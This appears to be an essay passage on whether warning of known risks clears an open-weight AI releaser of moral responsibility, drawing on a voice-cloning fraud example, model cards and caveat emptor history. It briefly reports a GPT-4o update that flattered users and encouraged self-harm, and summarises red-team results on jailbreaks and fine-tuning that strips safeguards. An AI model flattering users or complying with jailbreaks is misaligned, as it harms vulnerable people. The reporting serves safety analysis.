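# Whether disclosing known risks discharges an open-weight releaser's moral responsibility

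## Open-weight release, disclosure and the meanings of responsibility

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's involvement. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. People often call such models "open source", but many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The releaser is the person or organisation that decides to publish the weights.

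Many releasers also publish documentation describing what could go wrong. This is disclosure, which means telling recipients about a risk the releaser knows of. It differs from a disclaimer, which denies responsibility or liability and may not inform anyone of anything. Some people conclude that after a frank disclosure, those who go ahead are responsible for whatever happens next. Whether this is right depends largely on what "responsibility" means, which is easier to define once it is clear what a release involves.

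### What a releaser gives up

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a version that turns out badly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it could stop offering the file but could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

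After publishing a model's weights, developers also lose the ability to observe how people use it, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The claim has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself. Anyone who has the weights can remove the releaser's safeguards, and can do so quickly and cheaply according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

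None of this makes publication wrong. The same lack of central control lets outside researchers inspect a model, and it lets organisations run one on their own premises when sensitive data must stay there. The harm a release adds also depends on its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the increase in risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. But Tse and colleagues note that nobody can close an open model, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later.

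### From the releaser to the person harmed

Other parties usually handle the weights between their release and any harm to a victim. A hosting site stores and distributes the files. The best known, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. A modifier may alter the model and publish the result. A deployer builds a system on it, and a user operates that system. A third party is someone affected by the system who neither downloaded the model nor agreed to anything about it. One person can fill several of these roles. Tse and colleagues observe that ordinary users need no skill to obtain a model without safeguards, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and re-release the model.

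Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains, often across several jurisdictions, make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, addresses this problem in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) by asking what each actor could still have changed. The releaser controls training, testing and the decision to publish. The hosting site controls what it displays about a model's origin and which access restrictions it enforces. The deployer decides what the finished product can do and when a person must approve its actions, and the user controls deliberate misuse. Several actors may therefore share responsibility for a single incident. Buytaert still assigns the releaser a share, even though he firmly supports open weights and would block a release only in extreme cases.

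Suppose a company publishes a speech model. Its documentation states that the model can imitate real people's voices and that others can remove its watermark, a hidden signal that marks the audio as synthetic. A small firm reads this, downloads the model and builds a voice app on it. A fraudster uses the app to copy the voice of a pensioner's relative and telephones her with an invented emergency, and she loses her savings. The details favour the releaser, since its warning was true and specific and the firm read it, but the pensioner had never heard of the model.

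Katsaros's *Βόλος* (2026), a report for HuffPost Greece, describes how fraudsters in Volos used AI to copy the voice of an elderly woman's grandson and took her money and jewellery. In the United States, the FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report for 2025, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Older adults lost $352 million of that, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people. These sums include losses to fake profiles, forged identity documents and bogus videos, so cloned voices account for only part of them.

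The release is realistic too. Microsoft published a speech model called VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025. It removed the code on 5 September after finding that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025). The withdrawal was partial, since that page still links to the weights of one version. A larger version is available on Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* page, with sample code for cloning a voice from a recording. Its developers say they added an audible disclaimer and a watermark to guard against misuse, and they prohibit impersonation without the speaker's recorded consent.

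### Hart's captain

Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces a story that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to show how many things people mean by "responsible". A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship and everyone else aboard. He was rumoured to be insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found him criminally responsible for negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property.

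*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a captain's duty to keep people safe. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, interpret this broadly to include duties that any moral agent has, such as operating heavy machinery with care. On their reading, a releaser cannot escape duties of care just because "publisher of weights" is not a recognised profession.

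*Causal responsibility* is a contribution to what happened. Storms can have it as well as captains, and by itself it implies no criticism. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini 2013) gives the example of a party guest who knocks over a vase. The guest caused the breakage whether or not he meant to, but an angry host who asks who is responsible usually wants to know more than who caused it. In the voice-cloning case, the releaser, the firm and the fraudster are all causally responsible. The releaser's contribution is smaller if the fraudster would otherwise have found an equally good tool, so marginal risk matters morally as well as for policy.

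The doctors affirmed *capacity responsibility*, the ability to understand and control one's conduct. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which applies Hart's scheme to AI, assumes that people have this ability, including the people who make up institutions. It holds that AI systems can have tasks but not duties and are not moral agents, which rules out holding the speech model itself morally responsible. Rubel and colleagues add that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had access to the relevant facts about what she was doing. Disclosure counts against the releaser here, because a company that has written that its model can imitate real voices cannot later plead ignorance.

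The courts' verdicts concerned *liability responsibility*, which determines who must face a penalty or pay for the damage. A party can be liable without being at fault. Johnson's example is strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

Hart's four senses omit or blur some distinctions that the argument about disclosure needs. One concerns answerability, which a person has when others may rightly demand an explanation of what they did and why. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to give such an explanation, whether as a justification or an excuse, as the most basic kind of responsibility. He argues that no rule or authority can confer or remove it, because people have it simply as beings who act for reasons. If Gardner is right, a releaser cannot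 end its answerability by publishing a warning. When asked why it released the model, it can cite the warning as part of its answer, and the answer may be a good one. But Gardner accepts that people sometimes have no duty to explain themselves, so answerability alone does not show that the releaser owes the pensioner anything.

Responsibility can also mean blameworthiness, for which Johnson gives three conditions: the person had the capacity to understand and control her behaviour, she did something she was not supposed to do, and her act or omission was causally responsible for the harm. Her example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, so that a burglar gets in. The guard is to blame even though somebody else did the stealing. The releaser's capacity is not in doubt, and its causal contribution is hard to deny unless the fraudster had an equally good alternative. The dispute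 is therefore about whether the releaser did something it was not supposed to do. A warning fully answers that charge only if warning was all it was supposed to do.

Finally, a duty to repair is a duty to make good a loss or apologise for it. Such a duty often follows from wrongdoing, but Gardner mentions an insurer who must pay for storm damage even though nobody did wrong. A releaser who is not to blame may therefore still owe repair.

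### What "disclosure discharges responsibility" can mean

To discharge a duty is to fulfil it so completely that one owes nothing further under it. Once the different senses of responsibility are apart, the slogan that disclosure discharges responsibility breaks up into three claims:

- **The informing claim:** by disclosing the risk, the releaser has fulfilled its duty to inform.
- **The no-blame claim:** the releaser is not to blame for the harm that later results.
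- **The nothing-owed claim:** the releaser owes nobody anything further, whether explanation, help or repair.

The informing claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the speech company could have made its model much worse at copying strangers' voices, at little cost and with no loss to legitimate users, but did not bother. Its documentation is accurate and complete, and it has told the firm everything it had a duty to tell. It is still open to blame, because informing people of the danger was not its only duty regarding that danger. If it is to blame, it presumably owes the pensioner at least an apology, so the nothing-owed claim is false too.

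The no-blame claim can also be true when the nothing-owed claim is false. Suppose the company took every reasonable precaution and had good reasons to publish, but a month later learns that fraudsters are using apps built on its model. It cannot recall the copies, but the UK AI Security Institute lists measures that still help, such as stopping downloads, which slows a model's spread, and releasing a safer replacement, which can make the model obsolete sooner. Whether the company owes any of this depends on what it can do now and how burdensome that would be, and its earlier documentation does not settle that. Microsoft warns on the VibeVoice page that people can misuse synthetic speech for impersonation and fraud. When it found uses it had not intended, it still took the code down, citing responsible use of AI. That does not prove it had a duty to act, since companies withdraw products for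 many reasons, but it did not treat the warning as sufficient.

### The argument for discharge

People who think that disclosure clears the releaser usually have the no-blame or the nothing-owed claim in mind. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The releaser disclosed the risk.
2. Recipients who proceed knowingly take the risk on.
3. Whoever takes on a risk bears responsibility for its results.
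4. So the recipients bear responsibility for the results, and the releaser does not.

Premise 1 is true by construction in the voice-cloning case, but it is false in practice whenever a releaser warns vaguely or warns of something other than what goes wrong. Premise 2 draws its appeal from *caveat emptor* and informed consent. *Caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", is the rule that the recipient bears the risk of defects in what is acquired. Informed consent is the voluntary permission of a competent person who understands what she is permitting. Anyone who doubts that downloading a file after reading a warning resembles a purchase or consent is disputing premise 2.

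The objection from third parties, that the pensioner never saw the warning, shows that the phrase "take the risk on" is ambiguous. It might mean accepting a possible loss of one's own. In that sense the firm did take a risk on, since its app might fail or its reputation might suffer. But then premise 3 does not extend to the savings, which belonged to the pensioner. The phrase might instead mean committing to answer for other people's losses. That reading makes premise 3 much more plausible but premise 2 doubtful, because a firm can read a warning without making that commitment.

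Premises 1 to 3 also don't establish the conclusion, because they show at most that the firm is responsible. To infer that the releaser is not, one must assume that only one party can be responsible for a harm. Buytaert's account of shared control contradicts that assumption, and so does the bank guard example, since the guard and the burglar can both be at fault. The objection that caveats shift blame applies to the same assumption, which would make it easy to do what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, or obscuring one's own responsibility by bringing in another person or process.

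The worry that caveats encourage riskier releases could be correct even if every premise of the argument were true. If expecting a warning to clear them of responsibility leads releasers to publish models they would otherwise have fixed or held back, then general acceptance of the argument adds to the harm. That would be a reason not to adopt the argument as a rule for releasers, but whether it applies depends on how they actually behave.

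A defender of the releaser might point to the fraudster instead of the firm, since the fraudster's free choice came between the release and the loss. This may be a better defence, but it has little to do with disclosure, because if the fraudster's choice clears the releaser, it would also clear one that had published no warning.

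## What release documents say: warnings, disclaimers and use restrictions

The argument that disclosure discharges responsibility assumes that the releaser disclosed the risk. Whether it did depends on the documents that accompany the weights. The most important is the model card, a short description of the model with sections for matters such as intended uses and ethical considerations. Researchers at Google proposed this format in 2019. Large developers often add a technical report with test results. A licence sets the legal terms, and some releasers also publish a usage policy.

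### Five functions of a release document

Releasers use these documents for at least five purposes. The company behind the speech model in the voice-cloning case might write any of the following:

- Informing of a risk: "The model can copy a stranger's voice from a short recording, and anyone can strip out the watermark."
- Instructing recipients to add protections: "Check that the speaker has consented before you generate audio."
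- Forbidding a use: "You may not use the model to impersonate anyone."
- Denying responsibility: "We are not liable for any damage arising from this model."
- Reporting the releaser's own work: "We tested the model for misuse and added a watermark."

Only warnings count as disclosure, because only they describe a risk to recipients. A ban on impersonation suggests that the model may be good at it, but a developer can't learn from the ban how good it is or how easily a fraudster could remove the watermark. An instruction to check consent also only hints at a danger. A denial of liability gives no information about the model's risks, because the same wording could accompany a harmless model.

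Reports of the releaser's own work are harder to classify because a single sentence can have two functions. "We tested the model for misuse" mainly reassures readers. If the company adds that testers removed the watermark in half of their attempts, the report also discloses a residual risk, one that remains after the releaser's own precautions. Pointing to "the warnings in the model card" to defend a releaser therefore supports premise 1 only if the card contains the first of the five.

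### Warnings mixed with other statements

The first page of text in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) serves several of these functions. It warns, "Once they are released, determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. OpenAI adds that it could not then revoke access or introduce new protections. In the next paragraph, it tells some developers that they will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. It also says that others "will also make and implement their own decisions" about keeping their systems safe. This literally describes what happens to any open-weight model, but a reader could also take it as a transfer of responsibility.

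The introduction then describes how OpenAI imitated an attacker by training versions of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests and to perform better at biological and hacking tasks. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even these versions did not reach the "High" capability level in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI also compared the model with existing open models and found that at least one of them came close to matching it on most of the biological tests, which is a claim about marginal risk. Recipients can learn about only two kinds of danger from these results. A developer who worries about fraudulent messages cannot learn from them how much a fraudster could gain by fine-tuning the model.

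OpenAI discloses more than most developers about the weaknesses of its testing. It reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations that outside experts made about its attacker simulation, and it identifies three urgent ones that it did not adopt. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and was one of the reviewers, counts 9 of its 17 recommendations as incorporated. It believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that METR had marked as most urgent.

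The most useful disclosures for an ordinary deployer come later in the card. OpenAI tested whether the models keep to a developer's standing instructions when a user tries to override them. In one such test, gpt-oss-120b followed the developer's instructions in 78% of cases and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The card warns that developers may therefore be less able to block misuse through standing instructions alone. OpenAI also advises developers to filter the model's raw chain of thought, the working it produces before an answer, before showing it to users. It says it left this text unrestricted, so the text may breach its usual safety policies. Developers benefit from having the warning, the reason and the instruction together. Mixing these functions does harm only when an instruction or a reassuring test result replaces the warning.

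The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually specific warning about its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning a public model could compromise its protections, and that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, can extract dangerous content. The paper also describes a filter outside the model that DeepSeek uses in its own online service, but that people who download R1 do not get. The filter compares each user's query with a list of keywords, sends suspicious conversations to a second model for review, and can retract the answer.

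The researchers tested R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. Without the filter, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 8.5% with it. When the researchers added jailbreak prompts to the questions, the rates were 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. They recommend that developers build a similar filter, and they print the full instructions that DeepSeek gives its reviewing model, which developers can copy.

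But those numbers appear only in the supplement, and the main text gives a milder impression. There the researchers describe R1's inherent safety as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. In the supplement they class both models as "relatively unsafe", and GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaking was 30.4%, about a third of R1's. (The GPT-4o figure includes the effect of any filters OpenAI was running.) They also write that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but this is true only of the filtered service. Without filters, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, the worst result of any system they tested. The main text names fine-tuning as a danger, but none of the safety report's five parts measures how R1 behaves after fine-tuning.

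### Licences and usage policies

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences, much older than the models, and both disclaim the licensor's liability for damages. Under Apache 2.0, recipients also "assume any risks associated with" using the permissions it grants. This is close to the second premise of the argument for discharge, that recipients who proceed knowingly take on the risk. But the clause is the same for a spreadsheet add-on as for a powerful AI model, so accepting it is not evidence that a recipient knew of any particular danger.

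Readers can also think a disclaimer covers more than it does. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, summarises R1's licence as meaning that users "assume all risk of harm themselves". R1 uses the MIT licence, which has no such provision. It disclaims the authors' liability without assigning it to anyone else, and a person harmed by somebody else's use of R1 has not accepted the licence.

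Use restrictions range from detailed lists to almost nothing. OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long. It states OpenAI's aim that people use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, and it has the user agree to "comply with all applicable law". It names no particular dangers and forbids nothing that the law permits. DeepSeek released its earlier models under a custom licence, which it described as "informed by the model card" and which had a list of forbidden uses attached. For R1 it switched to the MIT licence, which it advertised in January 2025 as "clear open access". Because a list of prohibitions is not a warning, the switch removed restrictions without removing any warnings.

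A statement about unintended uses can still lead to real disclosure. In the technical report for gpt-oss-safeguard, a group of open models for classifying content, OpenAI explains that it did not intend the models for chat, but that people could use them that way because the weights are open. It therefore tested them as chat models and published the results. Developers can learn from these results what happens if someone uses the models for chat anyway, which they could not learn from a bare notice that chat is out of scope.

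Stability AI was much blunter when it released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It held that users were responsible for how they used the model, and its licence made them accountable for the images they generated. A year later, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten developers on how much they made public about their main models. Stability AI earned 14% of the available points on risks and none on mitigations for Stable Diffusion 2, compared with averages of 24% and 26%. These scores are for a later version, so they don't establish exactly what users knew in 2022, but they suggest that the company assigned responsibility to users more readily than it gave them information.

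### When and where recipients meet the warning

A good warning can also arrive too late. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. Its safety report draws on results recorded in April, and the version in *Nature* appeared in September, when Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) covered it. Developers who built on R1 in its first months could not have used the figures on unfiltered answers when deciding what protections to add.

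Inkling is an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives 15 July as the release date and begins with the licence and a list of intended uses for "developers building AI-powered applications". A day later, the programmer Simon Willison remarked that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs (Willison (2026), in *Inkling*). On 31 July, too late for anyone who downloaded Inkling in its first two weeks to have read it beforehand, the company published a blog post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which warns that "Open models also carry real misuse risks, and release is irreversible".

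In the same post the company reports its own safety tests, testing by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst behaviour. It concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This finding about marginal risk matters for judging the release, but it is less useful to a firm deploying the model, because it does not show how often the model will comply with harmful requests from the firm's customers.

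Documents also get separated from the model as it moves along the supply chain. NVIDIA's *Inkling* page, which gives developers access to the model through NVIDIA, has a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it, with a link to the original card. That is enough for developers who follow the link. In *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, the Hugging Face user Kenan023214 removed OpenAI's two-sentence policy from a repository. Little was lost, but a detailed warning would have been just as easy to delete.

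### What typical model cards contain

OpenAI and DeepSeek are large companies under close scrutiny, and most releasers publish far less. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) collected 2,347 model cards and introductory "readme" files from Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing software. The Hugging Face cards came from the 2,000 most downloaded models in December 2023. The researchers searched for ethics-related keywords, discarded irrelevant hits and near-identical texts, and classified the rest by hand. The error rates they measured for the keyword search imply that only about a quarter of the original documents had any ethics-related content. The percentages below apply to the 265 documents left at the end, so they overstate how common such statements are among models in general.

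| Function | Closest category used by Gao and colleagues | Share of the 265 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Informing of a risk | Risks in the model's behaviour | 49.4% |
| Instructing recipients | Mitigation advice for developers who build on the model | 28.3% |
| Forbidding or excluding a use | Out-of-scope uses | 26.8% |
| Reporting the releaser's own work | Mitigation during development | 17.0% |
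| Denying responsibility | Developers' disclaimers | 10.6% |

Documents that mentioned risks rarely went into detail. Of those covering behavioural risks, 75.3% only mentioned them briefly, 18.5% gave examples, and 6.2%, or about eight documents in the whole sample, reported measurements. Gao and colleagues remark that vague statements about bias "act more like a disclaimer" than like help for developers. By contrast, the card for one toxic-comment classifier had a table showing how well the classifier performed on comments about different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities.

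Of the documents, 28.3% included mitigation advice for developers who build on a model, but Gao and colleagues judged only about a third of that advice concrete enough to act on. Roughly one document in ten therefore gave usable advice, about the same proportion as disclaimed responsibility. For its language model StableBeluga, Stability AI wrote that "developers should perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications", without explaining how. The software company Salesforce gave more specific advice for its text generator CTRL, recommending that developers screen both the model's inputs and its outputs. Some statements were hard to assign to one function. The card for the language model Falcon-180B lists as out of scope any "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation", which is worded as a restriction but in effect tells deployers to do the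 assessment themselves.

Much of the text was also copied. In their sample, 21 documents used the same sentence to introduce the research on bias. Copying can be harmless, as in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), where the intended uses closely follow those of Inkling, a sibling model. It is a problem when releasers copy a risk statement without checking that it applies to their model.

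*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 sets of ethical guidelines with what model documentation contains. It also examined ten model cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five from models then trending on Hugging Face. Six of the ten discussed risks in some form. Four, all from the praised group, advised users on reducing them.

Puhlfürß and colleagues found that explaining which responsibilities developers disclaim gets "higher attention in practice" than in the guidelines. It also gets more attention than the other accountability items in their scheme, such as naming who is liable, giving people a way to contest harmful behaviour, or reporting harm to those affected. The evidence is limited, because it comes from three earlier studies of model cards, including that of Gao and colleagues, and none of the ten cards that the researchers read met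 this item. They also counted licence declarations as disclaimers, and nearly every release has a licence. Still, it is telling that the ten cards contained no procedure for contesting harm or handling claims, since such a procedure commits a releaser to further work and a disclaimer requires almost none.

Part of the explanation may be that developers do not agree on whose job documentation is. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. They found no clear norms about who should describe biases, risks in particular settings, or intended and unintended uses. Some developers doubted that responsible AI norms applied to open-source work at all. Tang and colleagues also point to earlier research in which fine-tuned versions often had sparser documentation than the original model, so recipients may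 get the least information about the versions that have changed most. In one industry study, certain fine-tuned versions were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content.

The largest companies are not generally becoming more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The 2025 edition used revised criteria and included new companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but some companies had stopped disclosing things they previously disclosed. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are more influential, averaged 30. The index covers much besides risk, including training data and energy use. On risk, it found that companies usually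 publish test results, but often with too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests.

### A standard for candid disclosure

Even if disclosure can clear a releaser of moral responsibility, a vague paragraph copied from another model's card is unlikely to do so. A fair test of the argument should therefore consider a releaser who has disclosed well. From here on, "candid disclosure" means disclosure that meets four conditions.

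A disclosure is specific when the releaser names the harm, explains how it could come about and gives any measurements it has. DeepSeek's figure of 85.9% for the unfiltered model meets this condition. A remark that a model "may produce inappropriate content" is too vague to meet it.

A complete disclosure covers everything the releaser knows about the risks, including unfavourable test results, safeguards that failed, and important dangers that nobody tested for. The releaser need not foresee everything or publish instructions for causing the harm. OpenAI's account of the recommendations it turned down is a good example, because a company that wanted only to reassure would have left it out.

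A warning is *prominent* if recipients see it before they download the weights, in a place where they would naturally look, and no more reassuring summary elsewhere contradicts it. DeepSeek's safety figures were specific but not prominent, because they came months after the weights and appeared in a supplement to a milder main text.

Finally, it is *addressed to those who can act*. A deployer needs to know which protections the weights lack and how to add them, and a hosting site may need to know which modified versions to look out for. Sometimes the releaser can supply a tool along with the advice. When Suno released its audio model Bark, it also published a classifier that detects Bark's output, which people other than the deployer can use.

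A disclaimer does not help a releaser meet any of these conditions, but a disclosure that includes one can still be candid. In the voice-cloning case, the speech company would meet the standard if its download page explained how short a recording the model needs, how often testers managed to remove the watermark, how a fraudster could use the cloned voice to pose as a relative, and how app builders could verify a speaker's consent. If the company did all this and the firm read every word before building its app, the facts would support discharge as strongly as they could, although the pensioner would still have lost her savings.

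## Caveat emptor: whether telling the recipient shifts the risk

Suppose the speech company has disclosed the risks candidly and the firm has read the whole disclosure. The argument for discharge then depends on its second premise, that recipients who proceed knowingly take on the risk. The oldest support for this premise comes from the law of sales. According to *Contractual Disclaimers of Warranty*, a note in the Washington University Law Quarterly, the early common law rule of *caveat emptor* placed the risk of a transaction on the buyer unless the seller gave an express warranty, a binding promise about the goods.

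The English case *Chandelor v Lopus* (1603) is an early statement of the rule. Lopus paid £100 for what the seller called a bezoar, a stone from an animal's gut that people credited with magical powers. It was not one. The judges held that calling the stone a bezoar was not a warranty, so Lopus had to show either that the seller had warranted it or that the seller had known it was not a bezoar.

Caveat emptor lets a seller keep quiet about defects, so a releaser who discloses known risks does much more than the rule requires. But the buyer bears the risk even when the seller says nothing, so disclosure is not what shifts it. Under this rule, a company that published its weights without mentioning voice cloning would be as free of responsibility as one that disclosed everything. Few people who defend candid releasers would accept that. They need a different rule, under which a seller who discloses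 the risks is relieved of responsibility and one who stays silent is not.

### The dispute over a seller's silence

Such a rule is older than *Chandelor*. In the third book of Cicero's *De Officiis*, a treatise on duties from 44 BC, a merchant brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine. He knows that other grain ships are close behind and that the price will fall when they arrive. Cicero asks whether he may keep this to himself, and assigns opposing answers to two Stoic philosophers. Diogenes of Babylon thinks he may, provided that he discloses the defects the law requires him to and deceives nobody. He argues that not mentioning a fact is different from concealing it. His pupil Antipater thinks the merchant must speak, because people have a duty to look after one another's interests.

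Cicero's second case is closer to a model release. A man sells a house with a good reputation, although he alone knows that it is unhealthy and that its timbers are rotten. Diogenes argues that the seller forced nobody to buy, and that a buyer who can use his own judgement has no grounds to complain of fraud. He adds that it would be absurd for an auctioneer to announce that he had an unhealthy house for sale. Antipater compares the seller to someone who deliberately sends a traveller the wrong way. Cicero sides with Antipater in both cases. He holds that silence becomes concealment when a person, for his own profit, keeps others ignorant of something they have an interest in knowing.

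Cicero also records that Roman jurists required a seller of land to make good any defect he knew of unless he had expressly named it. This rule is a much better precedent for the argument from disclosure than *caveat emptor*, because the seller's statement changes who bears the loss. The rule is also demanding, because a vague remark that the land might have problems would hardly count as naming a defect.

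In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas separated the two cases that Cicero had judged alike. In *Whether the seller is bound to state the defects*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he starts from the principle that it is always wrong to give anyone "an occasion of danger or loss". A seller who hides that a house is tottering or that food is poisonous does this, so he commits fraud and owes compensation. He need not point out an obvious defect, such as a horse's missing eye, if he asks a fair price. The grain merchant also need not mention the other ships, because his grain is sound and only its future price is in doubt, though Aquinas thinks it would be "exceedingly virtuous" of him to do so.

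Aquinas partly accepts the point about the auctioneer. He argues that announcing a defect to the whole crowd would scare off bidders before they had heard about the goods' merits, so the seller should tell each person who offers to buy. A prominent warning on a download page comes close to this, but it doesn't reach anyone who gets the weights from a re-uploaded copy without the documentation.

In the best-known American case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a buyer withheld news from the seller, although the headnote in the official report mistakenly describes the seller as the one who withheld it. Early on 19 February 1815, Hector Organ learned that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. Soon after sunrise he called on a New Orleans merchant, Francis Girault, to close a deal for 111 hogsheads of tobacco. Girault asked whether there was any news that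 might raise the price, and Organ did not answer. A handbill made the news public at eight o'clock that morning, and the tobacco's value rose by 30 to 50 per cent. The sellers took the tobacco back, and Organ sued.

Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share what he knew. He reasoned that such a duty would be hard to limit where the means of finding out were "equally accessible to both parties". But he also held that neither party could do anything to deceive the other, and he sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so.

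Organ's lawyer, Key, allowed that the silence might have been wrong in conscience, a concession that people who quote the maxim usually don't make. He argued that it was lawful anyway, since "the sphere of morality is more extensive than the limits of civil jurisdiction", and that *caveat emptor* could never have entered the law if law and ethics had the same scope. A footnote to the case translates the French jurist Pothier, who made a similar distinction. Pothier thought that hiding a defect was unjust even at a fair price, because it set a trap for the buyer's freedom to refuse. He also reported that courts seldom enforced this duty, since trade would suffer if buyers could easily undo their contracts. Protecting trade is a respectable reason for a court to turn a buyer away, but it does not show that the seller behaved well.

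### The argument at its strongest

A defender of the releaser can build a stronger argument than the bare maxim from the most persuasive parts of these texts. The argument is that a recipient takes on the risk if he has the same access to the relevant facts as the supplier, is free to decline, and pays a price that reflects the risk. If a sound house would sell for 100 coins and a buyer pays 40 for one that he knows has rotten beams, the discount of 60 compensates him for the risk of repairs, so he can't fairly ask the seller to pay when the beams give way. On this argument, the release of the speech model meets all three conditions, because candid disclosure gives the firm the facts, nobody makes it download the model, and the price is zero.

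The freedom to decline is the easiest of the three conditions to grant. The firm could have chosen another model or another business, so it has little to complain of if its app fails because the cloned voices sound tinny. The other two conditions fit a free download less well.

A price reflects a risk only if it would have been higher without the risk. Openly licensed weights are usually free whether the model is harmless or dangerous, so the recipient gets no discount for the danger. The transfer is closer to a gift than a sale, which helps the releaser in one respect. People usually expect less of a giver than of a seller, and a firm that received a valuable model for nothing can hardly say it overpaid. Pothier, too, based his strict duty of candour on the equality that a contract of sale requires between what each side gives and receives. But Aquinas's reason for disclosure does not depend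 on price, since poisonous food is just as dangerous when given away. And if the releaser gains customers or prestige from the gift, it can't claim the full leniency due to a disinterested donor.

Girault could have learned of the peace by waiting for the handbill, but nobody can discover what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. The recipient has to test it, while the releaser already knows how it trained the model and what its own testers found. Aquinas answered the argument that buyers should rely on their own judgement by saying that people can judge only what is apparent to them, and his answer applies here.

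Candid disclosure removes much of this advantage, and open weights remove some more, because recipients can test the model for as long as they like. A large company might even learn things the releaser missed, but a two-person firm probably won't and has to trust the releaser's measurements. The condition is therefore true of some recipients and only roughly true of others, even when they all read the same excellent model card.

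The analogy is weakest where the "defect" is something the recipient wants. Rotten beams make a house worth less to almost any buyer, so a warned buyer has a selfish reason to inspect them, repair them or walk away. *Caveat emptor* relies on this self-interest. The firm downloaded the speech model because it can copy a stranger's voice from a short recording, and that same ability is a danger. A fraudster who read that testers could remove the watermark would have another reason to use the model.

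The honest firm might still add consent checks out of decency or fear of bad publicity. But it doesn't stand to lose the pensioner's savings, so the warning gives it much less reason for care than a warning about rotten beams gives someone who plans to sleep under them. Aquinas came close to this problem when he observed that goods with a defect in one respect may be useful in others. But he had in mind a buyer with a different use for the goods, and did not consider one who wanted them for their dangerous feature.

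### Which losses the rule covers

*Caveat emptor* determines which party to a transfer bears a loss. If the speech model crashes on long recordings and the firm loses subscribers, the firm bears the loss, which seems fair as well as lawful if the releaser candidly disclosed the flaw. The releaser then owes the firm nothing for that loss, which is a limited version of the nothing-owed claim.

The pensioner's savings were never part of the transfer, and the rule does not assign them to anyone. It also does not settle whether the releaser should have made the transfer at all. Someone who sells accurately labelled poison to a customer he knows is planning a murder has been completely honest with the customer, but he has still done wrong, and that wrong is not the customer's to forgive. Nothing suggests that the speech company knew of any such plan, but the example shows that honesty towards the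 recipient and care for everyone else are separate duties.

### "As is" terms in software

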